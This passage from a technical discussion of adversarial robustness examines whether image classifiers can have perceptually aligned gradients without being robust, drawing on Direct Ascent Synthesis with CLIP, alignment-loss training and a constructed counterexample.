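The part of the gradient that comes from the 4-by-4 copy has only 16 independent values per colour channel, so it cannot look like fine-grained noise. This gives the full gradient a coarse structure whether or not the network is robust. It is still the classifier's true gradient, because the shrinking is part of the classifier.

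### Aligned pictures from standard models

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, moved the resolutions out of the model and into the search. They searched for an image that standard CLIP models would match to a given text, and wrote it as a sum of components:

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r U_r P_r\Big).$$

The components $P_r$ range from a single pixel to 224 by 224 pixels, and tanh keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The search improves all components at once. In 100 steps, it produced detailed pictures of subjects such as a volcanic eruption and Cambridge on a winter night, with no additional training.

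The models' plain gradients are not aligned in the same way. When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got noise. Averaging over three models and over randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image gave some structure, and adding the resolutions gave a coherent picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had seen a similar progression, in which noise and shifts alone revealed the shapes of buildings.

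A short calculation shows what the resolutions do. Ignore the tanh and let $g$ be the gradient of the text-matching score with respect to the pixels. A step of size $\alpha$ on every component changes the image by

$$\alpha \sum_r U_r U_r^\top g.$$

The search therefore follows a filtered version of the gradient. If a component is enlarged by repeating its pixels, the 1-by-1 component sums the gradient over all 50,176 positions and moves every pixel by that total. A uniform change in brightness gets a step 50,176 times as large through this component as through the full-resolution one, while fine static mostly cancels out. A small enough filtered step still raises the score, but the filtering favours broad shapes.

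Fort and Whitaker suggest that access to a model's generative abilities may depend more on the optimisation than on the architecture. In their experiment, the change in optimisation explains why they got a picture instead of noise, since the models stayed the same. The information about what a volcano looks like must still come from the models, because filtering noise only produces blurry noise. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, which an explanation based only on optimisation would not predict.

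The starting image can matter just as much. Jiang and colleagues report an FID of 30.7 for one adversarially trained network when the search started from images built from the data's principal components, and 177.9 when it started from a different kind of image.

Direct ascent synthesis is therefore evidence that standard models contain class information people can recognise, but not that their plain gradients are aligned. SmoothGrad also suggests that standard models contain this information. Fort and Whitaker did not measure robust accuracy, but they cite earlier work in which small, easily found changes fooled CLIP models, so substantial robustness is unlikely.

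### Models trained to have aligned gradients

If alignment and robustness were independent, training for alignment alone should produce a clean example. Ganz and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the classification loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x z_c,\; t_c(x)\big)\Big).$$

The target $t_c(x)$ is the direction in which the image should change to look more like class $c$. The simplest targets point from the image to a representative $r_c$ of the class, such as one training image, the average image of the class or the nearest example. Targets can also come from a diffusion model. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so the term does not implicitly penalize the gradient norm.

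The networks were substantially more robust than standard ones, and robustness increased with alignment. Adding the term to existing adversarial training methods also raised robustness by up to 5.25%. Both these networks and the edge-matching Swin-B are too robust to be examples of alignment without robustness.

There is a plausible reason for the gain. Suppose the class gradients match the simple targets and have equal proportions, so that $\nabla_x z_c = k(r_c - x)$ for every class. Then

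$$\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_j = k(r_i - r_j).$$

The gradient used to distinguish two classes points from a representative of one to a representative of the other. By Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' formula, such a gradient should make a linear classifier more robust. It makes a deep network more robust only if its direction stays roughly the same along the path between the two representatives.

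### Is there a clean case?

One can construct a clean case if alignment means only that the displayed gradient looks right. Take a standard two-class network with almost no robustness and a photograph $x_0$, and change one logit:

$$\tilde z_1(x) = z_1(x) + \eta \tanh\Big(\frac{v \cdot (x - x_0)}{\eta}\Big).$$

The logit changes by at most $\eta$, which can be tiny, but its gradient at $x_0$ changes by exactly $v$. If $v$ is a desired picture minus the existing gradient of $z_1 - z_2$, the loss gradient shows that picture. Similar terms that fade with distance can do this at every test image, with almost no effect on robust accuracy. The altered network would still fail the generative test, because the added term stops changing a short distance from each test image.

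Among trained networks, the multi-resolution ensemble comes closest to having aligned gradients without robustness. Its images were made with ordinary gradient steps, and its low accuracy was measured with adapted attacks at a stated budget. But that accuracy was 11% on 100 images, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, while a standard network scores about 0%, so the ensemble may still have some robustness. A stronger attack might remove the remaining accuracy, or the ensemble might be much more robust at 1/255 or 2/255, like the networks that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at small budgets. Running adapted attacks at those budgets on the same ensemble that generates the images would show whether its gradients are aligned without robustness or need only a small amount of it.
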